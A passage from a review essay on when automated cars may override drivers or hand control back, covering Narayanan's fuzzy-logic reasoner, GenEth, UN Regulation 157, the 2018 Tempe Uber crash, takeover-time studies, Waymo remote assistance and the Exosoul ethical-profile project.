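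Two fuzzy statements joined by "and" are usually true to the lower of their two degrees. If a woman is tall to degree 0.9 and old to degree 0.4, she is tall and old to degree 0.4. An if-then rule applies to the degree that its condition is true.

Each of Narayanan's two scales has two rules. If distance, lane position and speed are all low risk, taking control is wrong on one scale and bad on the other. If all three are high risk, taking control is right and good. His published parameters can be used to work through an example. Suppose a driver is doing 70 mph, close behind another vehicle and near the edge of her lane. The distance and lane sensors give readings up to 10, with higher numbers for greater risk.

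| Sensor | Reading | Degree of low risk | Degree of high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Lane position | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Speed | 70 mph | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The degree of high risk for speed is 0 up to 40 mph and rises linearly to 1 at 80 mph, so at 70 mph it is 0.75. The lane reading belongs partly to both sets, which fuzzy logic allows.

Each rule applies only as strongly as the lowest of its values. For the low-risk rule, these are 0, 0.5 and 0.25, so it does not apply. For the high-risk rule, they are 1, 1 and 0.75, so it applies with a strength of 0.75. To convert this strength to a score from 1 to 10, the software uses another curve, which shows how far each score counts as "taking control is right". The curve rises from 0 at a score of 4 to 1 at a score of 7. The software cuts it off at a height of 0.75 and finds the balance point of the area underneath, which is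 about 7.6. The curve for "good" starts and levels off earlier, so its balance point is lower, at about 6.8.

A final stage applies the two principles in the same way. A score of 7.6 counts as right to degree 0.86 and a score of 6.8 counts as good to degree 1, so the first principle applies with a strength of 0.86. The balance point of the last curve is about 6.5. Narayanan treats less than 5 as no reason to take control, 5 up to 6 as a grey area, and 6 or more as a reason, so the car takes control.

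### What happens to the driver's autonomy

The good/bad scale is supposed to represent the driver's autonomy, but it uses the same three sensors, membership functions and rule conditions as the right/wrong scale. Only the output curves differ. The two scales therefore always agree, and the hard case, in which taking control is right but bad, can never come up. A skilled driver who has chosen her line and a drunk one who has drifted into it get the same scores on both scales if their sensor readings match.

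The fine gradations also mostly disappear by the last stage. With the distance and lane readings at their maximum, the final score is about 6.4 at 45 mph and 6.5 at 80 mph. Once the high-risk rule applies even weakly, the score jumps past the threshold and then hardly changes.

A more dangerous flaw is that each rule joins its conditions with "and", so it applies only when all of them are met. Suppose a driver is closing on the vehicle ahead at 90 mph but keeping exactly to the centre of her lane. The low-risk rule does not apply because of the distance, and the high-risk rule does not apply because of the lane. When no rule applies, the software sets the output to the middle of its range, here 5.5, according to MathWorks' *Evaluate fuzzy inference system*. The car would therefore treat an imminent collision as a moral grey area. Three sensors with two risk levels each have eight combinations,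 but Narayanan wrote rules for only two. NI's *Complete rule bases*, a guide from another maker of control software, recommends either a rule for every combination of inputs or a deliberately chosen default.

### The simulations

Narayanan ran the reasoner for ten units of simulated time. Speed rose and fell once between 0 and 100 mph, lane position went through two cycles, and distance went through four. Of the 308 samples, 227 gave no reason to take control, 61 gave a reason, and 20 fell into the grey area. The software sampled more often when the values were changing quickly, so these counts don't show proportions of driving time.

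He then trained learning programs to predict the three outcomes from the sensor readings and the two scores. One program, which produces rules, classified every sample correctly, including samples held back from its training. A small neural network classified 95 per cent of the held-back samples correctly, but it got only 5 of the 20 grey ones right and classified 9 of the other 15 as reasons to take control. These results measure how well a program can copy the reasoner. Perfect accuracy is not very surprising, because the two scores fully determine the outcome. No driver or ethicist judged whether the outcomes were correct.

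One learned rule justifies a takeover when the distance reading is at least 5, the lane reading is at least 8 and the speed is over 66 mph. The speed limit in this rule is the lowest speed at which all three signals happened to be risky together in the simulation. Nothing in the published functions changes at 66 mph, and different cycles would have produced a different limit.

Narayanan also asked which scale had more influence on the final score. It was right/wrong in one statistical analysis and good/bad in another. Neither analysis is much use, because the scores in his learned rules fit his published parameters only if the labels of the two scales have been swapped somewhere. He suggests that a robot nursing old people might have curves that give more weight to autonomy, so that patients do not feel controlled. But with his present design, new curves would not help the robot notice when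 a patient minds being controlled.

A separate test dealt with a dilemma in which a child is crossing in front of the car. The car cannot stop in time and can avoid her only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would almost certainly kill an adult. The car already has control, so this tests its choice of victim, not whether it should override a driver. The inputs were the risk of death straight ahead, the risk of death from swerving, and the age of the pedestrian ahead. Narayanan generated 26 samples and split them at the median score into "brake and go straight" and "brake and swerve", which guaranteed two groups of roughly equal size. In the learned rules, the car goes straight if the pedestrian ahead is over 30, and swerves for someone under 20 unless swerving is very likely to kill. The inputs do not include the age of the person on the pavement, who might also be a child.

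### Learning from cases instead

Five years earlier, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had taken the opposite approach to the same question in *GenEth* (2014). They asked ethicists to decide particular cases and had a program work out a general principle from the answers.

The program for assisted driving uses five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. An ethicist scores each possible action on each duty, with positive numbers for fulfilling it and negative numbers for violating it. The program then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one.

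| Situation | Better action | Its advantage on each duty |
|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | Autonomy +2 |
| She weaves in and out of her lane with nothing ahead | Take control | Lane +2, autonomy −2 |
| She speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave control | Autonomy +2, harm +2, speed limit −2 |
| She starts to brake for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | Collision +1, harm +4, autonomy −2 |
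| She greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | Speed limit +4, autonomy −2 |
| She has not braked for a person ahead and cannot change lanes | Take control | Harm +2, autonomy −2 |

The program starts with a principle that accepts every preference, including the wrong ones. It then raises the minimum advantage required on each duty until the principle rejects all the wrong preferences. It learns from the first case that the better action must not be much worse for autonomy. The second case breaks that rule, because taking control from a weaving driver is two points worse for her autonomy. The program therefore adds an alternative clause, under which a one-point advantage on lane keeping is enough.

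After six cases, an action is preferable if it does at least one point better on lane keeping, preventing collisions or preventing harm. It is also preferable if it does better on the speed limit and is at most one point worse on harm, which excludes the drive to hospital. A last clause favours an action that is at most one point worse on lane keeping, autonomy, the speed limit and harm. Any one-point gain in lane keeping or safety justifies a takeover, whatever the effect on the driver's autonomy, so her autonomy matters mostly under the last clause, when little else is at stake.

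The six cases leave gaps in the principle. If a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, the lane-keeping clause supports taking control and the harm clause supports leaving it with her, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, and adding this one would make the program tighten the lane-keeping clause.

They tested the principles for driving and three other domains on five ethicists, who answered 28 questions each. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. This is stronger evidence than Narayanan offers for his reasoner. But 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist's answers, agreement was 85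 per cent. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later applied the method to a simulated robot and a real one.

Narayanan understood the Andersons' earlier work of this kind to require features that are either present or absent, and he doubted that these could represent how the importance of a driver's autonomy varies with the sensor readings. He also asked how the program would handle missing or inexact values, and warned that people who score the features may introduce their own biases.

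Anderson and Anderson do not seem to have replied, but *GenEth* already answers part of the first objection, because its features come in degrees, scored from −2 to 2 in the driving cases. Narayanan still has a point about the feature he mentions, autonomy. In all six cases, taking control scores −1 for autonomy and leaving it scores +1, so overriding a driver counts as equally serious whether she is rushing to hospital or wandering between lanes. Anderson and Anderson leave time and probability to other parts of the system, which must supply the values before the principle can apply, so the problem of inexact data remains unsolved. Narayanan repeated the objection in a 2023 review without mentioning the degrees.

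### Who drew the curves

Narayanan's main claim for his method is that it reduces human bias. The reasoner generates its own training data by simulation, so nobody has to label examples. People supply only the first principles and the membership functions, and Narayanan considers the principles uncontroversial.

The results depend mostly on the membership functions, though, and he chose these himself "for demonstration purposes", leaving future designers to choose better ones. According to MathWorks, a membership function can be any curve between 0 and 1 that suits the designer, and the interpretation of fuzzy sets is inherently subjective.

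Suppose another designer decides that speed becomes risky at 60 mph instead of 40. A driver doing 45 mph with the other two readings at their maximum no longer triggers the high-risk rule. Her score falls from about 6.4 to 5.5, and she keeps control. Whether a car may override someone at 45 mph depends on a threshold that nobody has defended. A program trained on the simulated data will learn the same threshold, so the simulation passes on the designer's judgement. The simulation does avoid inheriting prejudices from a large body of human decisions, but Anderson and Anderson's scores are easier to dispute, since each clause of their principle comes from cases that a critic can read.

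One principle in the dilemma test is also controversial, because it holds that avoiding a pedestrian is good if the pedestrian is young. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents in 2017, according to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre. In TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview for his university in Munich, commission member Christoph Lütge was asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He said that cars should not decide on the basis of personal characteristics. Many people would still prefer to save the child, so the principle is defensible, but it needs an argument.

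Narayanan applied the method to lethal robots in 2020. Narayanan (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, describes using a simulation to generate a thousand sample cases from which a vehicle or battlefield drone could learn. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), other researchers base decisions on a calculated level of ethical risk. They suggest consulting ethicists, lawyers, social scientists and the machine's beneficiaries about its rules. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) concludes from a short survey of the field that nobody has yet fully built and validated a fuzzy system for ethical decisions.

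### Giving control back

Narayanan discusses handback in one paragraph. He proposes leaving control with the driver when the readings are low risk, and suggests that if the car has control when the readings become low risk, it should hand control back.

Returning control makes sense because the danger was the only justification for overriding the driver, and it has passed. If it would be bad to take control from someone who is driving safely, it is also bad to keep it from her once she could drive safely again. Otherwise she would lose control for the rest of the journey because of a single mistake. On this view, she should not have to earn control back, and the car should keep it only if there is a reason that justifies doing so.

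But low readings after a takeover show only that the car is driving safely. If a driver falls asleep at 70 mph and drifts towards the edge of her lane, the car takes control, slows to 38 mph, drops back from the vehicle ahead and returns to the centre of the lane. All three readings are now low risk and the final score is about 4.7, so the car returns control to the driver, who is still asleep. When she drifts again, it takes control again. Each step follows the rule, much as each of Friday's almost 50 postponements did.

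The model has no input for whether the driver is awake, has her hands on the wheel, has noticed the takeover or knows that control is about to return. Narayanan asks when the car may hand control back "even if the driver does not take back control". That would leave nobody driving, which hardly respects the driver's autonomy, since she can exercise control only if she knows she has it and is fit to use it.

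When the car should return control also depends on why it took over. Maurer, Erbach and colleagues (2018), in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, point out that a driver may have failed to see a danger, seen it and steered badly, been endangered by someone else's mistake, or created the danger on purpose. Narayanan's three readings could be identical in all four cases. A driver endangered by another car running a red light can have control back as soon as she is ready. For a driver who fell asleep, a clear road is not enough reason to return control, and the car clearly should not return it promptly to a driver who was aiming at a pedestrian.

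Maurer and colleagues used a driving simulator at Bosch, the car-parts manufacturer, to test how people respond when a car overrides them. Each of 24 participants drove two routes. On one, a police car sped across a junction, and the participant's car braked and steered to avoid it. On the other, participants missed a turning while writing a message on their phones, and the car braked hard and made the turn for them. Half the participants heard a beep, and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

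After experiencing the safety function, 23 of the 24 participants said they wanted it in their own cars. They had mixed views about the car correcting their route, which suggests that drivers care about the reason for a takeover as well as its results. When they later answered a more general question about giving up control in critical situations, only eight were willing, ten were undecided and six wanted to drive without automation. The participants were Bosch employees and people from a nearby university, nearly all keen on technology, so the general public might be warier.

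The videos are the most useful evidence on how to return control to the driver. During the emergency manoeuvre, most participants kept pressing the accelerator. If the car had returned control as soon as it was clear of the police car, many of them would have accelerated without consciously choosing to. Some who heard the explanation lifted their feet and then waited, unsure whether they were in charge, and one asked, "may I now drive again?" Another told the car that it was lying, because he thought he had been in control of the situation. Maurer and colleagues list returning control as an open problem.

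A car could wait for a sign that the driver is ready before returning control, such as a steady grip on the wheel or a spoken confirmation. This would protect a sleeping driver, but it could also lock out a competent one because a camera misread her face. The burden of proof would then shift back to her. A reasonable compromise might be to require a simple confirmation when the car took over because of someone else's mistake, and a stricter check when it took over because the driver showed signs of sleep or illness.

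Later proposals address parts of the problem. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) separates a "Co-Pilot", which the driver can override at any time, from a "Guardian", which overrides the driver only in life-threatening situations and explains the intervention to her afterwards. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) proposes replacing a sudden return of control with a period in which driver and car steer together, adjusted to the driver's preferences. That would have helped the participants who had their feet on the accelerator, but a sleeping driver could not share the steering, however gradual the transition.

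In his 2023 review, Narayanan warns against handing control to a driver too late for her to react. He also imagines a future level of automation at which a machine with a moral sense returns control to people in cases of moral indecision. These two ideas conflict when the car is moving fast. In his 2019 model, a driver closing on another vehicle at 90 mph from the centre of her lane produces such indecision, and she may have a second or two to resolve it.

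## Handing control to drivers and remote operators on public roads

Traffic researchers have measured what drivers can do in the few seconds after a car returns control to them. Their work is the largest body of evidence on what happens when a machine passes control to a person. In these studies, the car passes control because it has reached the end of the road it can handle, lost a sensor or failed to interpret what is ahead. The reason is always safety or competence, not ethics.

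The evidence still bears on ethical handovers, because anyone who receives control has to notice the handover, understand the situation and act. A driver who is given control because the decision is hers to make would also have to weigh the choice, so the times measured on roads and in simulators are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the time she would need.

### Levels of driving automation

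SAE International, a standards body for the car industry, sorts driving automation into six levels. Narayanan summarises the 2014 version by how much attention each level requires of the driver.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All the driving |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed in specific situations | The rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and intervenes when necessary |
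| 3 | Steers, controls speed and watches the road | Stays ready to take back control |
| 4 | All the driving, even if nobody answers a request to intervene | May respond to a request |
| 5 | The whole journey | Nothing |

At level 2, the driver stays in charge. The United Nations rules for such assistance systems leave responsibility with her because the system does not completely take over the driving. Level 3 is more awkward because the driver may stop watching the road but has to resume driving when the car prompts her, possibly in a situation she hasn't seen develop.

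### The transition demand

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep to their lane by themselves for long periods. They may do so only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation came into force in January 2021. It originally limited these cars to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but cars approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by themselves to reach a safer stopping place.

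When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. It must show a visual signal along with a sound or vibration, and switch off any film or game on its own screens. It keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds and include something the driver can feel.

If she still does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting, but after a severe failure it may start at once. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It does not move off again without the driver, who has to restart the engine before she can use the system again.

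Because of these limits, when an event is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before getting there. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres during the 10-second wait and another 160 metres while braking, so it must issue the demand at least 19 seconds and half a kilometre before the event.

The scheme resembles Friday's rule of asking, waiting five minutes and then deciding alone, except that the car stops instead of acting on a prediction of what the driver would have wanted. Stopping is usually tolerable whatever she would have chosen, and she can interrupt the manoeuvre at any point by taking control.

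The regulation also covers the sleeping driver, to whom Narayanan's reasoner would have returned control. The car must monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not confirmed two of them in the last 30 seconds, it warns her, and within another 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. When she takes hold of the wheel in response, the car releases control only if it confirms that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road or the mirrors. She can also override it by steering or braking firmly enough.

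In an emergency, when only braking harder than 5 metres per second squared would avoid a collision, the car must brake or swerve without first requesting that the driver take over, using full braking force if necessary. The system may stay on until the danger has passed, even if the driver tries to switch it off, and it continues to drive afterwards. This would have helped the participants in Maurer and colleagues' simulator, who kept pressing the accelerator while the car was avoiding a collision.

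### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo, and its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

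| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registered an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The software switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
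| 2.6 | It classed her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classed her as a bicycle directly ahead, found that it could no longer steer around her, and held back its brakes for one second without an alert |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
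| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel, which switched the automation off |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had worked. The software, however, discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it treated Herzberg as a new object each time and never determined that she was crossing. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

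Uber had chosen to restrict automatic braking because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When a situation called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator stepped in. If the permitted braking could not prevent the crash after that second, the software did not use it to soften the impact. Regulation 157 requires a car to act by itself in the kind of emergency that Uber left to a person.

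The NTSB's figures show that person could have done little by then. The car was about 73 feet from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. It needed about 68 feet to stop with the full braking force that police measured on that road, ignoring the time brakes take to build up pressure. The remaining 5 feet would have given a driver less than a tenth of a second to react, though a computer might have reacted in time. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

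Vasquez had a much better chance to prevent the crash earlier. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time. Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and records show that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout.

An earlier handover suggests that she could respond to the car's alerts. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she had control 3 seconds later. If the car had sounded an alert when it first detected an object, the same delay would have put her in control 2.6 seconds before impact, with just enough time to stop. A car that did this for every object it couldn't classify would sound alerts constantly, so this wouldn't be a practical design. But the comparison shows that the alert she received, with the car some 12 feet from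 Herzberg, was useless because it came too late, not because she ignored alerts.

### Who absorbed the blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It listed contributing factors that included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs. The board investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign legal fault.

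Prosecutors declined to charge Uber criminally, and the company soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, while her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the show was playing on another phone. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

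Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, had already used the Tempe crash to illustrate a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Elish's main examples are two older accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, and the indirect reading they used was misleading. Newspapers nevertheless reported the accident as human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot passed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft and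 crashed just over four minutes later. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. Elish points out that under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so the rules treat any failure by the pilot after that as the pilot's alone.

The Air France crash also shows that a fair handover requires more than time. The pilots had four minutes, ample time for a standard recovery, but alarms contradicted one another and neither pilot could feel the other's control inputs.

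Tempe fits the concept less well. Vasquez could probably have saved Herzberg's life simply by looking ahead, so some of the blame is fairly hers. But the NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. In the last quarter of 2017, it gave Vasquez a performance award.

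Anybody could have done the operator's job for the six seconds before the crash, but very few people could do it continuously through every shift. Whoever designed the job is responsible for demanding this. After the crash, Uber adopted measures that had already been available. It put a second person back in the car, shortened shifts behind the wheel to four hours, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, and let the car brake in emergencies.

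Experiments suggest that the public tends to judge such cases much as the Arizona prosecutors did. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Both made mistakes in the Tempe crash, since the software misread the pedestrian and the operator was not looking. The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that legislators should set the standards instead. Reactions to a short written story may not predict how jurors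 would decide after a long trial, but they are probably a fair guide to how people respond to news reports, which Elish considers important in forming moral crumple zones.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its technicians that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. Apart from patients' reports of pain, the technicians had no sign that anything was wrong, so nobody could claim that they should have stepped in. People are easier to blame when they appear to have had a chance to intervene, and a designer who adds a last-second handover creates that appearance without giving them a real chance to act.

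### How long people need

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers resume control from automation of level 2 or higher. Traffic researchers call this interval "takeover time". They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and combined both kinds of evidence in one statistical model.

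Mean response times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone or doing a visual task. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already had a handover in the same experiment, and when the car requested the handover with sound or vibration rather than visuals alone. Age had no consistent effect.

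The 2.72-second figure is an average of averages, so it is not a reliable measure of the time people need. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers may have taken far longer, and the slowest responses are the ones that lead to crashes. The meta-analysis also found that the spread of times grows with the mean, so a distraction that slows the average driver slows the slowest drivers even more.

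As an invented example, suppose that takeover times have a lognormal distribution, with a long tail of slow responses, a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If a car allows 3 seconds, about 41 per cent of drivers will be too late. If it allows 10 seconds, only about one in 370 will. But if the drivers are watching films, and this doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, about one in 11 will be too late even with 10 seconds. A time limit that looks generous for the average driver can be too short for a large minority, which is why Regulation 157 needs the minimum risk manoeuvre as well as the 10 seconds.

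Takeover time also depends on how much time people think they have. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) cites the meta-analysis's finding that drivers with a larger time budget generally take longer to resume control but perform better afterwards. A quick response may therefore reflect alarm rather than readiness. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) also reports a strong effect of the time budget. It used 753 simulated handovers to build models that predict how fast drivers respond and how close they come to a collision, and the models were accurate for another 729 handovers. Traffic density and previous practice also had strong effects, while age and the driver's other activity explained little.

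Findings on distraction differ somewhat. In the meta-analysis, handheld devices and visual tasks were associated with slower responses, but in the models such tasks had only a minor role in the outcome. This may be because the researchers measured different things, since a driver who puts down her phone late can still avoid the obstacle. Designers should give people more time to take over, because this helps whatever they were doing.

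None of these experiments asked drivers to make a moral choice. A driver in a simulator has to avoid a stationary car, which almost everyone agrees she should do. If an automated car handed over control because two possible actions would harm different people, the driver would first have to understand who was at risk and then decide what she thought was right. This is unlikely to take less time than braking for an obstacle.

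### Remote assistance for driverless fleets

Driverless taxis pass difficult questions to remote staff. Waymo, the largest American operator, described its system in a 2024 article, *Fleet response*. A car that meets a confusing situation sends a question to a remote assistant, who can see its camera views. The assistant may answer the question, tell the car that a lane is closed, or propose a path. The car still does all the driving, including steering and braking, and can reject a suggestion it judges unsafe.

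This handover is much narrower than the one in Regulation 157. The assistant makes one judgement, such as whether a road is closed, while the car still makes every decision needed within a second. This arrangement avoids the problem of takeover time because the car can usually wait safely for an answer.

A car can wait for remote help only if enough staff are on duty to provide it. In February 2026, Waymo told the US senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The number of robots one person can look after, known as fan-out, depends on how often the robots need help. A ratio of one to 43 works if requests for help are rare and independent of each other.

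On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars asked remote assistants for help at once. The cars can treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone stops, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm this first. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the surge in requests had created a backlog. Some cars stood still in the road and added to the congestion. Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, but it can block traffic across a city when every car does it. If 280 cars ask 70 assistants at the same moment and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last cars wait two minutes.

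A prompt answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its warning signals on. The assistant said no, and the car drove past while children could have been crossing. The NTSB, which was already investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, described the mistake in a preliminary report. The car had been right to stop, so the handover made its behaviour worse. Because the assistant saw only what the cameras showed and had little time to look, remote assistants risk becoming a new moral crumple zone.

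The opposite failure, in which a car acts on its own when it should have requested human help, can be worse. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was meant to be the low-risk option, but once the taxi had stopped, waiting for a person to look at the cameras would have had almost no downside. Regulation 157 requires a car that has been in a collision to follow national traffic rules, for instance by stopping, and to issue a transition demand.

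### When a handover is wrong

A handover gives someone control only if she has enough time to notice, understand, decide and act before the outcome is settled. The estimate of how long this takes has to be based on the slower people who might receive control, in the state they are likely to be in, rather than on an alert volunteer of average speed. In the Tempe crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any plausible operator to respond. It made the operator appear to be in control and shifted much of the blame to her.

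The alert itself did no harm, and a car braking with full force may as well warn its driver too, in case she can help. Uber's mistake was to withhold the brakes on the assumption that the driver would act, when the car could still do something and she could not. A machine should therefore keep doing what it can until the person taking over has shown that she is in control. Under Regulation 157, which follows this principle, the car must keep driving during a transition demand and check the driver's attention before handing over control.

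This reasoning may suit safety better than ethics when a driver can decide but is likely to decide badly. If the decision belongs to her, deciding for her may be a wrong of its own, since an entitlement to decide includes an entitlement to make mistakes. This concern has much less force when she cannot decide at all. If she has half a second, the outcome will be whatever the car does by default, and its designers chose that default. Passing her the decision then only hides the fact that they determined the outcome.

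Refusing such handovers means the designers' values govern what happens on the road. This is a real loss, and the remedy is to involve people earlier. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) use the traffic psychologist John Michon's three levels of control. Operational control means working the pedals and the wheel, tactical control covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, and strategic control covers the purpose of the trip, the route and the risks worth taking. They argue that conditional automation, in which the driver can still step in, is better for people's control over driving decisions, while full automation is better for their freedom to live as they wish because it offers greater benefits through mobility. In their view, designers should start from the kinds of autonomy worth protecting rather than from the SAE levels.

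The evidence on takeover times supports dividing control by type of choice. People can make strategic choices well before they matter, and a car can prompt them again during the journey if circumstances change. The car can hand over tactical choices if it detects the need early enough, but an emergency leaves no time to hand over operational ones. A passenger could tell a car before setting off that she would rather arrive late than have it overtake cyclists closely, and the car could apply her preference without consulting her each time it approaches a cyclist. She should not be able to choose greater risks for the cyclists, who have no say in her settings.

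## Exosoul and HALO: recording what a person finds ethically acceptable

Exosoul, a long-running project at the University of L'Aquila and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, proposes that people carry their ethical preferences from one system to the next. A passenger who has told one car how closely it may overtake cyclists would then not have to tell the next car. The project's researchers envisage a "software exoskeleton", a program that holds its user's ethical profile and mediates between her and the digital systems she deals with. It would block or change any interaction she would find morally unacceptable.

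HALO applied the idea to adjustable autonomy. According to SWEN Research Group's *HALO*, the project ran from September 2023 to September 2025 and aimed to let users express moral preferences, such as those about privacy or dignity, and control how AI components, software agents and people share autonomy.

*The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, an essay from Exosoul, explains why users might need such a program. A system that serves people in order of arrival is fair by design, but it may stop someone from giving her place to an older woman. No law forbids the swap, but the software doesn't provide for it. The essay argues that manufacturers can guarantee hard ethics, which is what the law requires, but that nobody looks after each user's soft ethics, the choices that the law leaves open. Unless a user can express her own choices, the system applies its default.

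### What the researchers built

In a 2022 plan for the exoskeleton, a new user answers a questionnaire and receives a default profile. When she visits a website or opens an app, a program identifies any ethical question, uses her profile to answer it, and fills in a form or acts accordingly. She confirms each choice, and her corrections gradually customise the profile.

The researchers have carried out parts of this plan. They ran questionnaires, sorted respondents into groups, tested a program that recommends privacy settings, and developed a formal model of moral preferences. *RobEthiChor* (2025) describes working software in which robots use ethical profiles to negotiate for their users. The complete exoskeleton remains a proposal, as does HALO's idea of using a profile to decide when a person should take over from a machine. In November 2025 the Exosoul group was due to discuss a reference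 architecture (a general blueprint) for ethically aware autonomous systems.

### Privacy profiles

Privacy is a natural place to start because people already make ethical choices through their privacy settings. In *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society*, Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) reused data from an earlier study of a fitness app, with 444 items about fitness, the app and more general matters.

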